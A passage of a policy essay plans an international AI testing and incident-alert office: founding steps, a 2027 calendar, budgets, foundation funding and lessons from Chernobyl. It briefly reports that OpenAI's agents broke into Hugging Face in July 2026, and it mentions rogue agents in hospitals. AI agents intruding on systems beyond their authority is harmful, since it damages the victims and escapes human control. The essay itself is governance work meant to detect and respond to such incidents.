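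The year ends with the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), which cites The Economist. Andy Burnham wants leaders there to agree his "Manchester Compact", which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has put this ahead of its own AI law. By coincidence, Guterres's year ends four days before the summit.

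None of these meetings will create an institution unless a few governments come with one already under way. They are useful mainly as deadlines.

### Five steps

The durations below are estimates. They assume the eight founders proposed earlier (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Norway, Singapore, Kenya and either South Korea or Australia) and a first programme limited to testing and warnings.

| Step | Who acts | Decision to take | Duration | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
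|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Written mandate | Carney, with four or more other leaders | The job, the lead official, the starting money and the deadline | 2–3 months | The text names a person and a sum | The text promises to "explore" |
| 2. Preparatory office | Canada as host; finance ministries | Who pays and who lends staff | 3–4 months to open | Staff have left their old desks | The work rotates among ministries |
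| 3. Early service | AISI and Singapore, with the office | What counts as an incident and who gets the alert | 4–6 months to a trial | A government acts on an alert | Members read the news first |
| 4. Charter | Foreign ministries and their lawyers | Dues, votes, secrecy and exit | 9–15 months | Bills reach parliaments within three months of signing | Negotiators keep adding subjects |
| 5. Permanent seat and budget | Parliaments and the host country | Ratification and the first assessed dues | 12–24 months after signing | A newly elected government pays on time | The office lives on one-year grants |

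Several steps overlap. Lawyers should draft the charter while testers set up the service, because a year of real work will show the lawyers which rules the service needs.

A mandate would instruct named officials to build the institution that the September call by Finland and Norway asked UN members to explore. It need only be a page long, and five signatures would be enough to begin. Mark Carney is the natural person to circulate it, and Jonas Gahr Støre, who recruited signatories for the September call, could help.

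The page should say that if a government has not agreed by the deadline, the others will go ahead and keep its place open. Otherwise, one slow government could hold up the rest. Leaders should also put a senior official from each country in charge and publish the names, because leaders can lose office soon after hosting an AI summit, as Sunak and Yoon did.

More signatures would not strengthen the mandate. Nine governments had signed the Paris Call when Government.nl published it on 10 November, and two weeks later Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 leaders had signed. The Call promises a "structured framework for cooperation" but sets up no office to run one, and that omission probably helped it gain signatures so quickly.

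The office could start with fifteen people. At the $300,000 a year already assumed for each specialist, they would cost $4.5 million a year, or about $560,000 for each of eight governments. The office needs a few lawyers and diplomats, but at least half its staff should be testers and incident analysts, or it will only produce papers about an institution.

A preparatory body can do valuable work without a treaty in force, even for decades, provided its members keep paying. CERN had a provisional council for more than two years before its convention took effect. The preparatory commission for the nuclear test-ban treaty opened in Vienna in 1997, but the treaty has never entered into force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The commission still built a worldwide monitoring network, which detected all six of North Korea's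 declared nuclear tests.

Most of them pay the commission by formula, though, as they would pay a permanent organisation. The AI office should also charge its members by formula from its second year, so that it doesn't repeat the summits' mistake of relying on whichever government is willing to pay.

**The service.** Incident alerts are the best candidate, because Lawrence Wong has already proposed a pilot and users can report incidents without a developer's permission. The office would need a standard form, a severity scale and a duty officer. It could adapt existing proposals. In New Delhi, OECD head Mathias Cormann described a common reporting framework that could in time grow into an international response centre, according to Digital Watch. The form should also take up Delangue's suggestion by asking anyone who reports a rogue agent, such as a hospital, to attach the agent's full log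 if they have it.

A shared monitoring team would be particularly useful to small states. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that a buyer of AI must be able to say "that's it. No more". A government that can shut off an AI system still has to know when to do so. Barbados has no team watching for misbehaving agents around the clock, but eight governments together could afford one.

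The office should also run one joint test of a popular open-weight model in English, French, Korean and Swahili. The UN's scientific panel has just recommended that countries test AI systems in their own languages to find out where the systems are unsafe. The founders would then have a published result to show in Geneva or New York, including work supplied by Kenya.

Whether anyone acts differently because of an alert is a better measure of the service than how many alerts the office sends. The service has justified its budget if, for example, a Norwegian grid operator postpones an installation because of a Singaporean report, but something is wrong if Australia learns about the next intrusion from a journalist.

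Negotiators will be tempted to add subjects to the charter. One minister will want a paragraph on jobs, another will want one on children's safety, and each addition will bring a new ministry into the negotiations. The lead officials should refuse anything the service doesn't need. They should also open the charter for signature on a fixed date, even if only five states are ready, because five ratifications could be enough to bring it into force.

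Parliaments must approve the seat and budget, so leaders can't hurry this step much. In the meantime, the office should keep providing the service, under the same director if possible. The main test of the institution's support will come after the first change of government in a large member state, when a finance minister who had no part in founding it has to approve the dues.

### A calendar for 2027

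| When | Fixed event | Target for the founders | Risk of slipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | New Secretary-General due on 1 January | Leaders sign the mandate | Medium: France may prefer to wait for its election |
| April–May | French presidential election; UN Dialogue in New York, 3–4 May | The office opens with its first five staff | High: little money is free mid-year |
| June | Geneva AI summit, 21–22 June | The office publishes its incident form and a draft charter | Medium |
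| July–September | Kenyan general election in August; new UN session in September | The alert service begins a trial, and testers publish one joint result | Medium: members may disagree over secrecy |
| November | End of Guterres's year, 23 November; G20 in Manchester, 27–28 November | The charter opens for signature | Very high: spring 2028 is more likely |
| December | | Signatories send the charter to their parliaments | Very high, for the same reason |

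By the end of 2027 the founders could reasonably have an office, a trial service and a nearly finished charter. They will not have a permanent institution, because ratification would take until late 2028 at the earliest and quite possibly until 2029.

Funding is the most likely cause of early delay. France and Germany budget by calendar year, so they will have fixed most of their 2027 spending before anyone signs a mandate. Britain, Canada and Singapore start their financial years in April. Those three should pay for the first nine months, and France and Germany can start contributing in January 2028.

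A November signing would come about eight months after the mandate. Even at the pace of the landmine treaty, which took 14 months, the charter would not be signed until May 2028. The Manchester summit is still a useful target because officials work faster when a summit is approaching, but nobody should call missing it a failure.

The Manchester summit also presents a political problem, because Burnham's compact needs American and Chinese consent. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. In the autumn, British officials might ask the other founders to delay the charter to avoid annoying Washington before the summit. Canada should therefore set the signing date, and the leaders should agree in the mandate that the charter does not depend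 on the compact.

The same goes for the UN framework. If governments negotiate one, the office could contribute its incident scale and testing methods, and later do some of the independent evaluation that Guterres asked for. The founders will have lost nothing by starting even if governments don't negotiate a framework.

### What speeds or stops momentum

A serious incident speeds up this process more than anything else. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and by late September leaders of 21 countries had signed a call for control and the Security Council had met. Other factors also contributed, including warnings from the developers themselves. But attention fades, and ministers will probably be dealing with something else by the time a service is ready to start.

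A new loss of access would have a similar effect, but perhaps for less time. European politicians demanded shared computing during the controls of June 2026, but most of the urgency faded when access returned after 18 days. Governments cannot negotiate a mandate from nothing in 18 days, though they might sign one if they already had the text. Restored or privileged access can harm the project more than a cut-off, because it removes the grievance of the governments with the most to contribute.

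Elections matter most in France and Kenya in 2027. A French president who disliked international bodies could withdraw the testers Macron had lent, and a new Kenyan government might review its predecessor's promises. The founders can limit the damage by signing fixed-term contracts for staff loans before the votes. Britain, Germany and Norway need not hold national elections in 2027.

### Start-up money from foundations

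Foundations can provide money before finance ministries do. Harris and Deb want them to fund an interim AI institution and see foundation money as a kind of risk capital, which can pay for an experiment that may fail. The interim body would bring together governments that are writing incompatible rules, gather technical and legal experts, and publish what it learned. Deb worked for a large philanthropic organisation when he wrote this, so he knew the field but also had a professional interest in a bigger role for philanthropy.

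The sums are manageable. By one estimate of past grants, a $4.5 million office would cost about a quarter of what American foundations gave for AI governance in an average year between 2018 and 2023. In the Bridgetown Call to Action, the UN and Barbados have also asked foundations to pay for AI capacity, and a grant for Kenyan testers would meet that request.

Foundation funding carries two risks. Governments may let the foundations go on paying, which would leave the institution dependent on a few boards of trustees instead of on law. Also, some of the donors who care most about AI safety have money in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, for example, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. His concern about AI is plainly sincere, and he has called for the laboratories to slow down. But a developer that received a bad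 test result would still object that an investor in its rival helps fund the office.

Foundation money could cover up to half of the office's budget in its first year, a quarter in its second and nothing after that. It should pay for training, legal drafting and the incident form. Governments should pay anyone who tests a model. Donors should declare their holdings in AI developers, as member states would.

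### Acting in a crisis or building slowly

Those who want to wait for a crisis have some historical support. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliged them to notify one another of nuclear accidents. It took effect that October, faster than any AI agreement has moved.

But those governments had help that AI negotiators lack. The International Atomic Energy Agency was almost thirty years old and could provide staff and a meeting place. It had also published guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985, which gave the negotiators a text to work from. A convention on the safety of the power plants themselves took until 1994. The accident made it easy to agree on warnings, which required little of governments, but agreeing on standards was much harder because they required far more.

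A body founded after a crisis also tends to be designed around that crisis. After a break-in by AI agents, ministers would want cybersecurity specialists and might forget about biology. They would have little patience for Kenya's view on votes or India's on spyware. Frightened governments might also accept the quickest offer, which could well be a Washington-led coalition with no independent testing.

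Building the institution slowly has its own risks. A charter that takes four years to write could describe AI systems nobody uses any more, and each year brings elections and new private deals with developers. Officials can also mistake preparation for progress, as they arguably did during three years of summits.

The founders should do most of the preparation in calm conditions and have the mandate and the alert agreement ready for a crisis. Both are short enough to sign within days, and an emergency is a good time to sign them. Rules on votes, dues and secrecy need longer, because members will still be bound by them after the emergency has passed. Anything the founders sign in a hurry should expire after eighteen months unless the charter has replaced it, so that they have to return and finish the work.
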